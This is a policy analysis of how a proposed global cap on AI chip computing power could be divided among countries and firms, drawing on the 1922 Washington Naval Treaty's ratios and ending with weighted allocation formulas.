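# Dividing a Global Limit on AI Computing Power Among Countries and Companies

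## What would be divided, and who holds it now

A compute cap is a proposed international limit on the supply of AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI. "Compute" means the processing capacity of those chips. People who propose such limits mostly want to slow or halt the development of AI systems that nobody yet knows how to control, and they focus on chips because advanced AI needs very large numbers of them. No governments have agreed to a cap. If some did, they would also have to set each country's quota, or share of the permitted total, and somebody in each country would have to divide that quota among companies, public bodies and researchers.

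Negotiators would start from a very unequal distribution of compute. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running data collection from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. Other ways of counting put China's share anywhere from 5% to 14%, so negotiators would have to settle how to count compute before they could negotiate how to divide it.

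### Chips as a countable good

An AI chip does many simple calculations in parallel, mostly multiplication and addition. Engineers measure its speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, which most people in the field use as a yardstick, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a leading AI project needs tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, each draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

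Few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of them, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all of them, with Huawei's as the main exception. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into each chip, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A monitoring agency could therefore count most new AI chips at a handful of factories. It could usually tell them from phone chips made in the same factories. AI chips have unusually large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and special components for multiplying matrices, according to the notes to a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Algorithms and data, the other main ingredients of AI progress, could not be counted this way because anyone with a copy can make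 another.

Counting chips that have already left factories is harder. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI reads the gap as a sign of smuggling.

### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Chips differ too much in power for a treaty to simply count them. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, relays an estimate from Epoch's data that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute. If so, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. A treaty that counted chips would therefore put China's share at nearly twice what it would be if the treaty measured processing power.

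The most common unit of computing power in research is the H100-equivalent (H100e). To convert a quantity of one chip model, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. (An 8-bit operation uses numbers that are eight binary digits long; shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process.) An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, and Google's TPUv7 about 4,614 trillion, or 2.33 times as many, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

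US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. If a chip works at several precisions, the highest result counts. The H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and the TPUv7 has a TPP of 4,614 × 8, or about 36,900. The ratio is again 2.33. TPP is the only one of the two units that a government has written into national limits. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes how Washington defined its 2025 caps on chip exports to individual countries in TPP and left weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 out of the count.

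The choice of unit can change how much a chip counts. For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at both 8 and 16 bits counts as half an H100 by its 8-bit speed. By TPP, it counts as a full H100, because its TPP is 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. A country with many such chips would double their measured total by persuading others to use TPP instead of 8-bit speed.

Both units also leave out features that affect a chip's usefulness, above all the size and speed of its memory and of its links to other chips. Epoch AI warns that the work one H100e can do varies with the chip and the task, and that the conversion is most accurate for training and less accurate for inference (running finished models). According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, while its compute grew 2.6 times. So a state with a fixed quota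 in H100e could run more and more AI by replacing old chips with ones that have better memory.

### A limit on output or a limit on holdings

A cap could limit how many new chips the world makes each year. Each holder would then get a production quota, which limits the new chips it may make or receive in a given period. Alternatively, a cap could limit how much compute exists at any one time, and each holder would get a stockpile ceiling, which limits the total compute it may possess.

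A production quota would have to be divided according to who buys the chips, because dividing it by place of manufacture would give Taiwan nearly the whole cap. Buyers' shares of recent output differ from their shares of the accumulated stock. 何 reports that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% for the whole period since 2022. The United States would therefore get a slightly larger share if the division were based on the latest year's purchases.

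Any figure for the stock also goes out of date fast. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that growth is steady, three-fifths of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, Google's partner in making its TPU chips, shipped TPUs equal to about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million. A treaty that took December 2025 as its baseline date, the date on which holdings are counted, would therefore rely on outdated figures.

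### Shares by country

Most of the disagreement among published national shares of AI computing power comes from different ways of deciding which country a chip counts towards. Suppose an American cloud company builds a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese AI developer. The chips could count towards Malaysia's share because of their location, the United States' because an American company owns them, or China's because a Chinese developer uses them.

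Epoch's newest release, the AI Chip Imports explorer of October 2026, counts chips by destination. It combines customs records with estimates of domestic production, and it is the source of the 72% and 10% above. An older method, which relies on less complete data, is to map known data centres. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* did this with another Epoch dataset, which lists 786 computing clusters up to 2025, but only 482 of them had both a known location and a known performance. Chinese operators publish little, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which also used Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese totals as lower bounds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the dataset, cautions that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, since customers can rent many of these machines remotely.

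Ownership is a third basis. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses chip makers' revenues and buyers' disclosures to attribute each chip to the company that controls it, wherever the chip is located. Its total for China includes chips bought through official channels, including Huawei's, but excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include both, so it comes closest to measuring use.

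| What the figure counts | United States | China | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute by country of destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Mapped clusters, to 2025 | 77.6% | 10.8% | Visuals for Humans |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025, official purchases | 71% (five largest firms only) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Compute within Chinese users' reach, including smuggled chips and foreign cloud | no figure | about 14% (2.8 million of 20 million H100e) | ChinaTalk |

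The American total is about 7 times the Chinese total in the first two rows and about 14 times in the third. The first two probably agree partly by luck, since many clusters are missing from the map. ChinaTalk's estimate has a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, or 9% to 24% of the world total. It isn't directly comparable with the American figures because it includes compute that Chinese companies rent from American clouds, which already counts as American in the other rows. A treaty that counted compute by who uses it would have to subtract this rented compute from the American total.

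Smuggled chips account for a good part of the gap between the 5% and the higher figures. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's. Adding it to official purchases raises China's share to about 8% and lowers the ratio to about 9 to 1. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a December analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If that figure covers whole facilities, which use roughly twice the power of the chips alone, and all the chips were 700-watt H100s, it would equal about 1.1 million H100e, or more if some chips were newer. That is well above Epoch's median but within its range, and SemiAnalysis published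 its count about seven months after Epoch's.

If a treaty handed out quotas in proportion to existing holdings, China would have to declare the smuggled chips to get credit for them.

### Shares by company

Most of the American share belongs to very few firms. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100e, about a quarter of the world total and several times what all Chinese companies had bought through official channels. Nearly 4 million of Google's H100e came from its own TPU chips.

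The best-known AI developers hardly appear in these figures because they rent their hardware. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mostly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed electric capacity that the company uses about 1.7 million H100e, which is over 8% of the world total at the end of 2025 and more than all of China's official purchases. If a government issued quotas to owners, OpenAI would get almost nothing and would depend on the companies it rents from for nearly all its compute.

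Owners use their chips for many things besides building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Google divides its stock among its research laboratory Google DeepMind, its own products and its cloud customers. Meta runs its feeds and advertising on large AI models that choose what each user sees. Epoch judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so a cap aimed at frontier AI would also affect search engines, advertising and cloud customers.

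Governments own little AI computing power. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what it calls "sovereign AI", meaning computing projects that governments outside the United States support or arrange. Companies appear to own most of these projects, according to Epoch AI. In practice, a national quota would therefore restrict private companies in nearly every country.

### Shares in the draft agreements

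Most of the draft treaties on AI don't specify how much computing power each country or company would get, usually because they limit something other than the total.

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) proposes a limit on the computation that may go into any one AI system, and the limit is the same for every developer. One developer's use does not reduce the amount available to others, so there is nothing to divide. A country with a hundred times as many chips as its neighbour may train a hundred times as many systems, provided that each stays under the limit.

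The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e (about half a million dollars' worth of chips at 2025 prices) together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would pass the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one, so the allowance is fairly safe while still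 being enough for a university laboratory or a small firm.

The limit of 16 H100e applies per site and is the same in every country. The proposal's outline sets no limit on how much compute a country may have inside monitored facilities, which instead depends on the terms of trade. According to the treaty notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, sales of AI chips among member states carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment do not, because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. States outside the treaty can buy neither, so the right to make and own chips becomes a reason to join. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member states through the cloud, though the notes suggest that members might end this too.

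MIRI's approach would allow only members to buy chips and would leave each member's share to the market. A poor country that signed could buy chips, but it would face the same prices and waiting lists as before. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a possible inducement for reluctant states but don't specify an amount. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and Scher and colleagues want changes to require the consent of only a few states. Other countries could join the council later, but at first they would have no vote on any division it adopted.

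The notes also include a fallback if monitoring of production fails, which is to ban all new AI chips. This would be a true cap on the world's compute. It would also divide that compute without negotiation, since every holder would keep what it had on the day of the ban. Allocating shares in proportion to existing holdings is called grandfathering. On Epoch's figures by destination, a ban in late 2026 would have left the United States with somewhat over 70% of the world's compute and China with about a tenth.

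Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty gives different duties to states with and without nuclear weapons, and promises access to civilian nuclear technology to those that accept its conditions, but it doesn't set percentage shares. A similar chip treaty would determine which states may buy chips and under what safeguards, but not how many they may buy.

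AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, would instead widen access by making all AI research public. It is a scenario that a group of forecasters use to recommend a policy they call Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Public research lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The introduction describes companies in several countries advancing slowly side by side but does not give each country's share of compute. Public research would spread knowledge of how to build AI, but companies would still need chips to use that knowledge.

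## The Washington Naval Treaty: how warship ratios were set and why they ended

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. It is the best-known case of rival powers dividing a strategic good by fixed shares. After the First World War, the American, British and Japanese navies had all started or planned a new generation of very large ships. Their governments were short of money, and each was building largely because the others were. The treaty stopped that race until the end of 1936. The five powers started from unequal holdings and had to agree on a unit, a baseline and a share for each, as the negotiators of a compute cap would.

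### Hughes's opening offer

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, read out a plan for scrapping particular ships, though delegates had expected him to welcome them with generalities. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) gives the full offer, which mainly concerned capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster battlecruisers. Hughes offered to scrap 15 unfinished American ships, on which the country had already spent more than $330 million, and enough old ones to bring the total to 845,740 tons. He asked Britain to give up 583,375 tons and Japan 448,928. None of the three would start a new capital ship for ten years. The United States would keep 18 ships, Britain 22 and Japan 10, and as these wore out the three navies would settle at a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6.

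Hughes based the shares on each navy's existing strength. According to Douglas, in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, the American navy's General Board had first drawn up plans based on what the navy needed, but these required a bigger American fleet. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, rejected the plans and worked with Admiral Pratt on using the existing fleets as the basis instead.

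The rule had the practical advantage of avoiding disputes over national need. Any power could argue that its long coast or scattered colonies entitled it to more ships, and no neutral test could settle such claims. In the U.S. State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes wrote that he had not selected a ratio for Japan, and that arguing from national needs would lead back to competitive building. The historical encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes his ratio as an "anchor" for the rest of the conference, and the final ratio among the three largest navies was the one he had opened with.

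### What counted as existing: the *Mutsu*

"Existing strength" was not a fully objective measure, because it depended on how unfinished ships were counted. Hughes included them, crediting each power with the work already done. The unfinished American ships on his list would have totaled 618,000 tons when complete and the Japanese ones 289,100 tons, or 47% as much, so including them lowered Japan's share. By his count, the ratio of American to Japanese strength was closer to 10 to 5 than 10 to 6, and he presented 10 to 6 as generous to Japan, whose naval experts wanted 10 to 7.

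The argument came to a head over one battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as launched but unfinished. Japanese newspapers objected that it was already in commission, according to a press report of 19 November 1921 in Papers Past's *The Naval Ratio*. Its commissioning is usually dated to 24 October, nineteen days before Hughes spoke. But Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, told Hughes on 2 December that it had entered commission two days earlier, according to Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from the 1930s that quotes the 1921 minutes. Katō added that the ship had already steamed 500 miles and that he could hardly justify scrapping it to the Japanese public.

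Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older battleship, the *Settsu*. That upset the balance, so Hughes proposed that the United States finish two of its own new ships. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, then protested that Britain had nothing comparable. The United States completed two ships and scrapped two old ones, and Britain gained the right to build two new ships in exchange for scrapping four old ones. The negotiators preserved the ratio by raising all three countries' planned ceilings by 5%, from 500,000 tons to 525,000 for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan.

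A compute treaty would raise the same dispute over chips ordered but not received, or received but not installed. The *Mutsu*'s tonnage was about 6% of the American ceiling. If sales of compute keep growing 2.5 times a year, chips sold in the latest three months account for about a fifth of all compute ever sold, so moving the baseline date by one quarter could matter more than the *Mutsu* did.

### The ceilings

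The ceilings below come from the *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy, and Japan* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States. Tonnages are in long tons (2,240 pounds). The fourth column includes the American and British exchanges of old ships for new ones.

| Power | Capital-ship ceiling | Share of US ceiling | Capital ships kept | Aircraft-carrier ceiling |
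| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 525,850 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 558,950 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 301,320 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | about 217,700 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | about 179,900 | 60,000 |

The ceilings and the fleets don't match because the ceilings applied to replacements. A power could keep the old ships that the treaty named and replace each one twenty years after its completion. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the ceilings equaled 15 ships of that size each for the United States and Britain, 9 for Japan, and 5 each for France and Italy. Apart from Britain's two extra ships, the three largest navies could not start any replacements until November 1931. Japan's replacement schedule, which ibiblio reproduces, runs to 1942. The treaty therefore froze roughly what each power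 had and planned to reach exact ratios two decades later.

France and Italy got their shares differently. Hughes left them out of his opening offer because the war had interrupted their shipbuilding, and the three largest navies bargained first. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), dated 5 December, records that the French ambassador passed on a request to join the talks, for fear that the others would adopt some principle that would prejudice France's case later. Eleven days later, The Spectator (1921) reported, the French delegates claimed the right to build ten battleships of 35,000 tons, enough to match Japan. Hughes appealed to the French premier, Aristide Briand, who gave way on capital ships. Italy insisted on the same number as France and got it.

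The carrier ceilings again gave Japan 60% of the American and British limit, but gave France and Italy 44%. They were much higher than in Hughes's offer, which had allowed 80,000 tons each to the United States and Britain and 48,000 to Japan. Carriers were new and few, so the powers had little existing strength to divide. They agreed to treat all their current carriers as experimental and replaceable at any time. The treaty also let each power convert two of its condemned capital ships into large carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which had both been on Hughes's scrapping list and later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

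### Why Japan accepted 60%

Cost was one reason Japan accepted a 60% ratio. John Maurer, a professor at the Naval War College, writes in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* that Japan's naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, and that the economy shrank by more than 8% that year. Katō had championed the building programme himself, but he knew Japan could not outspend the United States. Without a treaty, Japan would have fallen further behind as the American fleet grew, so it was better off accepting a ratio that limited both fleets.

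The Americans also knew how far Japan would compromise. A codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley read Japan's diplomatic cables, and according to the US Army it deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months. American Heritage writes that Tokyo had already decided to settle for 10 to 6 if necessary, so the American and British delegates only had to wait. It is hard to tell how much the codebreaking helped. The National Security Agency cautions that many of the office's records no longer exist and that nobody can check all of Yardley's claims, though its historians accept that the office's best-known work was for this conference. The US ambassador in Tokyo learned something similar by asking. *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State* reported in December that Foreign Minister Uchida meant to yield on the ratio as part of a wider Pacific settlement that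 included fortifications. Uchida had told the Privy Council, the emperor's advisers, that Japan must not become isolated.

In return for accepting a lower ratio, Japan got a freeze on fortifications in the western Pacific. Katō told Hughes on 2 December that he needed something to show the public at home, and suggested that the United States stop strengthening its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Hughes had said the day before that Americans would probably refuse to limit their right to fortify their own possessions, but he eventually agreed to a freeze that excluded Hawaii. Article XIX of the treaty froze defences and naval bases on most American and British islands in the western Pacific, including Hong Kong, and on Japanese islands such as Formosa (now Taiwan).

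A fleet needs docks, fuel and repair yards near where it fights. Without new bases in Guam or Manila, the larger American fleet would have had to operate thousands of miles from its main yards, while Japan's smaller fleet would fight close to home. Maurer concludes that the trade left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. Hughes gave up little he could have used, since he believed Congress would never pay for such bases in peacetime. Some American critics thought he had missed the point. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), on the Teaching American History site, called the argument over 6 or 7 a cloud of dust that hid Japan's real objective.

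### Named ships and the transfer ban

The treaty was easy to check because it named the 70 capital ships that the five powers could keep, 18 of them American, 22 British and 10 each for Japan, France and Italy. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, including those under construction. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, they had to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and either the armour or the engines. Within eighteen months, they had to sink the hull, break it up or convert it into a target. For new ships, each government had to tell the others when it authorised construction, when it laid the keel and what the ship's dimensions were. The treaty did not provide for inspectors.

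The negotiators measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with crew, weapons and stores but without fuel. Later refits could add at most 3,000 tons to a ship, and only for protection against air and submarine attack. With a few exceptions, no power could change a ship's side armour or main guns.

Article XVIII barred every party from giving, selling or transferring a warship to a foreign navy. Without this ban, a power could have passed its condemned ships to a friendly state and kept them available for a future war. Shipyards in the five countries could still build for outsiders, but only within the treaty's limits on size and guns, and a power at war could not seize the foreign ships in its yards. The ban took effect with the treaty, eighteen months after the signing, and the list of conference documents published by the U.S. Naval War College (1921)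 includes a separate resolution on ship sales in the interval. Governments also could not trade their tonnage allowances, so one that could not afford its full allowance had no way to sell the rest.

### The cruiser race

Hughes had wanted to limit every type of warship. His proposal included a combined 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers for each of the United States and Britain, and 270,000 for Japan. It also allowed the United States and Britain 90,000 tons of submarines each, and Japan 54,000. The conference adopted none of these limits. Britain wanted freedom to build cruisers to protect its empire's trade routes. France had accepted a battleship fleet a third the size of the American one but refused the same proportion in submarines, which it regarded as the defence of a country with few battleships. Britain responded by proposing to abolish submarines and offering to scrap its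 own 80,000 tons of them, but no other delegation agreed.

The treaty still limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies built to that maximum. By 1927, Time reported, the limit had produced a new type of fast cruiser, armed with 8-inch guns and costing about $10 million. Britain had 14 of them, Japan 4, France 3 and Italy 2, while the United States had 2 under construction.

Setting ratios by existing strength may have encouraged countries to build ships the treaty did not limit. According to a 1922 report in the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, Japan had a large programme of such ships and would get a much larger share if the next conference again divided tonnage by existing strength. Any government that expects this rule to be used again has a reason to build before the next baseline date. The same would apply to AI chips, which take much less time to install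 than a cruiser takes to build.

In 1927 the United States tried to extend the 5-5-3 ratio (the same as 10-10-6) to smaller warships at a conference in Geneva. France and Italy stayed away. The United States, Britain and Japan could not agree, partly because navies with different needs valued the same tonnage differently. Britain needed many cruisers to patrol trade routes and preferred small ones, while the Americans wanted to keep the maximum at 10,000 tons per ship rather than lower it to 6,000 or 8,000, according to Papers Past's *American Proposals*. The conference collapsed in August. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on naval limitation, calls this the low point of Anglo-American relations in the period.

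### London 1930 and the end of the treaty

The United States, Britain and Japan reached agreement in London in 1930 by giving up the single ratio. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* records that Japan's ambassador told the Americans before the conference that his country had never accepted 60% for anything but capital ships. Japan asked for 70% of the American tonnage in large cruisers. It got 60% on paper (108,400 tons to the American 180,000), along with about 70% in light cruisers and destroyers and parity in submarines, at 52,700 tons each. France and Italy did not accept these ceilings, but all five countries agreed to put off new battleships for another six years, to the end of 1936, according to the treaty text on NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

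In Japan the London treaty set off a fight within the navy. Officers around Admiral Katō Kanji, who had opposed the Washington ratio from the start, wanted a fleet equal to the American one. By early 1934 the government was moving toward their position. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* reports that Foreign Minister Hirota told parliament he doubted that limiting navies by ratios was rational. Japan then proposed a "common upper limit", which an American account on ibiblio describes as replacing 5-5-3 with 5-5-5 or 3-3-3. According to that account, the United States refused because the countries differed in needs and vulnerability, so equal fleets would make Japan superior. This argument rested on geography, which Hughes had excluded from the calculation in 1921.

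Under Article XXIII, the treaty would run until 31 December 1936 and continue after that until a party ended it with two years' notice. Notice by one party ended it for all five. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936, and walked out of the follow-up conference in London in January 1936. The treaty lapsed at the end of that year.

By then the United States and Japan had not laid down a single replacement battleship, and Britain had built only its two extra ones. The tonnage ceilings were mainly meant to govern the replacement of a whole battle fleet, and the three largest navies never used them for that. The list of named ships and the ban on building new ones were what restrained the navies. The powers had also lost trust in one another. When Britain suggested in 1936 renewing the freeze on fortifications alone, American officials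 refused to separate it from the larger bargain. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, said in the meeting Pell recorded that the United States had given up superiority in the Pacific in return for a pledge of stability and had not received it.

### Did the ratios cause the resentment?

Historians disagree about how much the ratios contributed to Japan's turn against the treaty, and their judgments of the conference have changed with the politics of their own day. Ernest May traces these changes in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*. Commentators in the 1920s praised Hughes's boldness. By the late 1930s many saw the conference as wishful thinking, and during the Cold War sceptics of nuclear arms control cited it as a warning about weak enforcement. In 1973 the political scientist Hedley Bull concluded instead that limits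 on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines.

There is good evidence that the ratio did some harm. Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese leader most in favour of a deal, warned in 1921 that the Japanese public would resent the 60% ratio and the loss of the *Mutsu*. A ratio is easy to put in a headline and to read as a national ranking. This one also gave the treaty's opponents in the navy a simple demand that lasted fifteen years.

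But the discontent was older than the treaty. Katō told Hughes that Tokyo had worked out its 70% figure some time before the conference, and Japan's navy had been planning for war with the United States before that. Maurer thinks the treaty served Japan's security well and that the navy's leaders rejected it because they wanted a bigger fleet. May puts more weight on the economy, arguing that the international order of the 1920s depended on American prosperity and collapsed in the Depression. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, which did the most to destroy trust and had little to do with battleship tonnage. On this evidence, the ratios probably determined how Japan left the system more than whether it left, but it's hard to be sure without knowing what Japan would have done if it had received 70%.

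In their own introduction, Goldstein and Maurer instead criticize naval limitation for leaving Britain and the United States too slow to rearm in the 1930s. This criticism assumes that the two countries would have built more without it. But Congress was reluctant to fund the navy throughout the 1920s, and Japan might well have passed 60% of the American fleet without the treaty.

### How well the analogy fits compute

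One of the largest differences between warships and AI compute is who owns them. Governments owned every ship on the treaty's lists, so they could order their navies to scrap them and absorb the loss. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a government that accepted a lower quota would have to impose it on them, perhaps with compensation. The financial motives also differ. Battleships were purely a cost to taxpayers, and Japan's treasury was relieved to stop paying for them. Companies buy chips because they expect to profit from them, so they would see a limit on purchases as lost income.

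Battleships in 1922 were much easier to count than AI chips are now. Each took years to build in one of a few large shipyards, and foreign governments could follow its progress in the newspapers. The treaty named all seventy capital ships that the five powers kept. AI chips number in the millions, and nobody knows exactly how many have been smuggled into China. A treaty could count new chips at the few factories that make them, but it would also need inspections to check where the chips went afterwards, which the naval treaty did not have.

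Because a battleship had a service life of twenty years, a navy could accept a ten-year building holiday and still have a fleet at the end of it. The powers later lengthened the period. The 1936 London agreement that followed the Washington system, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, treats a battleship as over-age only after 26 years. Owners replace AI chips after a few years, so the rules on replacement would matter almost at once. A list of permitted chips, if anyone could draw one up, would soon be out of date.

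Battleships improved slowly enough in the 1920s for tonnage to serve as a rough measure of their strength, especially with guns limited to 16 inches and refits to 3,000 added tons. But tonnage did not reflect the age of many of Britain's ships, or the way aircraft made battleships less important before the treaty ended. Compute would become a less accurate measure of capability more quickly, since the world's capacity to run AI agents has been growing much faster than compute itself. Two countries with equal quotas could have very unequal capabilities if one had newer chips or better software. Hughes worried mainly about competition in numbers, but a compute treaty would also have to deal with competition in quality, which the naval powers limited by capping the size and armament of each ship.

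The analogy between warships and AI chips is weakest on civilian use, because battleships had none. Military aircraft did have a close civilian counterpart, and the American planners of 1921 proposed no limit on them, arguing that navies could readily adapt commercial planes. The negotiators left aircraft out. For merchant ships, the treaty banned only peacetime preparations for arming them, and it still allowed owners to strengthen decks for guns of up to 6 inches. An AI chip that runs a search engine or an advertising system can often also train or run a frontier model without any physical conversion, so in this respect chips are more like aircraft than battleships.

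Hughes invited only the five powers that held most of the world's naval strength, and he settled the main ratio with just two of them. A first agreement on AI compute might also need few signatures, because the United States and China together hold about four-fifths of the AI compute sold since 2022. But while each of the three largest naval powers of 1922 could build its own ships, the United States and China both depend, to different degrees, on factories and machines in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose governments would have to help enforce any limit. The Dutch also made a request in 1921, for a large allotment of submarines, and Roosevelt advised against even discussing it because any exception to the three-power ratio would reopen the argument with France.

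## Formulas for national shares: existing holdings, population, GDP and mixtures

Hughes based the main naval ratio on the fleet each country already had. Negotiators could likewise base shares of a compute cap on existing holdings, or they could use population, GDP or a mixture of the three. The choice would greatly change some countries' shares. The United States, for example, would get 72% of the cap if existing holdings were the only criterion, and 4% if population were.

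### The weighted formula

Let H, P and G stand for one state's share of the world's compute, population and GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces in a year). A mixed allocation formula takes a weighted average of the three:

share of the cap = (a × H) + (b × P) + (c × G), where a + b + c = 1

The weights a, b and c are the same for every state. Setting a to 1 and the others to 0 gives pure grandfathering, and setting b to 1 instead gives every person an equal claim. Since the weights add up to one, the national quotas always add up to the cap, so negotiators could argue about the weights without reopening the debate over the cap.

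| | Holdings only | Population only | GDP only | One third each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 72% | 4% | 26% | 34% |
| China | 10% | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| European Union | 5% | 5% | 18% | 9% |
| India | 0.4% | 18% | 3% | 7% |
| Rest of the world | 13% | 55% | 36% | 35% |

Columns may not add up to 100% because of rounding. The American and Chinese holdings are Epoch AI's figures by country of destination, and the EU's comes from the Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones*, which also cites Epoch. India's is a rough guess. Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026) covers only the government's pool of AI chips. Introl's *India's GPU Infrastructure Revolution*, a vendor's blog post, estimates more than 80,000 in the whole country. If each matched an H100, 80,000 chips would be 0.4% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide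 by the end of 2025.

The population shares use United Nations estimates for 2025. The GDP shares use International Monetary Fund (IMF) projections for 2026, converted at market exchange rates. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* gives $31.8 trillion for the United States and $20.7 trillion for China. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) gives a world total of $123.6 trillion. Springboard India's *World Economic Outlook, 2026* gives $4.15 trillion for India. The EU's GDP is about $22 trillion.

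China has little at stake in the choice of weights, because its share of the cap stays between 10% and 17% whatever they are, while the American share can fall by 68 percentage points. Moving ten points of weight from holdings to population lowers the American share by 6.8 points, of which China receives 0.7, India 1.7 and the rest of the world outside the EU 4.3. A dispute over weights would therefore mostly set the United States against developing countries. China might still side with the developing countries for diplomatic reasons, or because a smaller American share would narrow the American lead over China in compute, which is about 7 to 1 on holdings alone and 2.3 to 1 with equal weights.

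A country whose share falls could still keep all its chips if the cap were high enough. With equal weights, the United States could do so if the cap were at least 2.1 times the world's present total (72 ÷ 34). With population alone, the cap would have to be about 17 times the present total, which would hardly limit computing power for several years.

### Existing holdings

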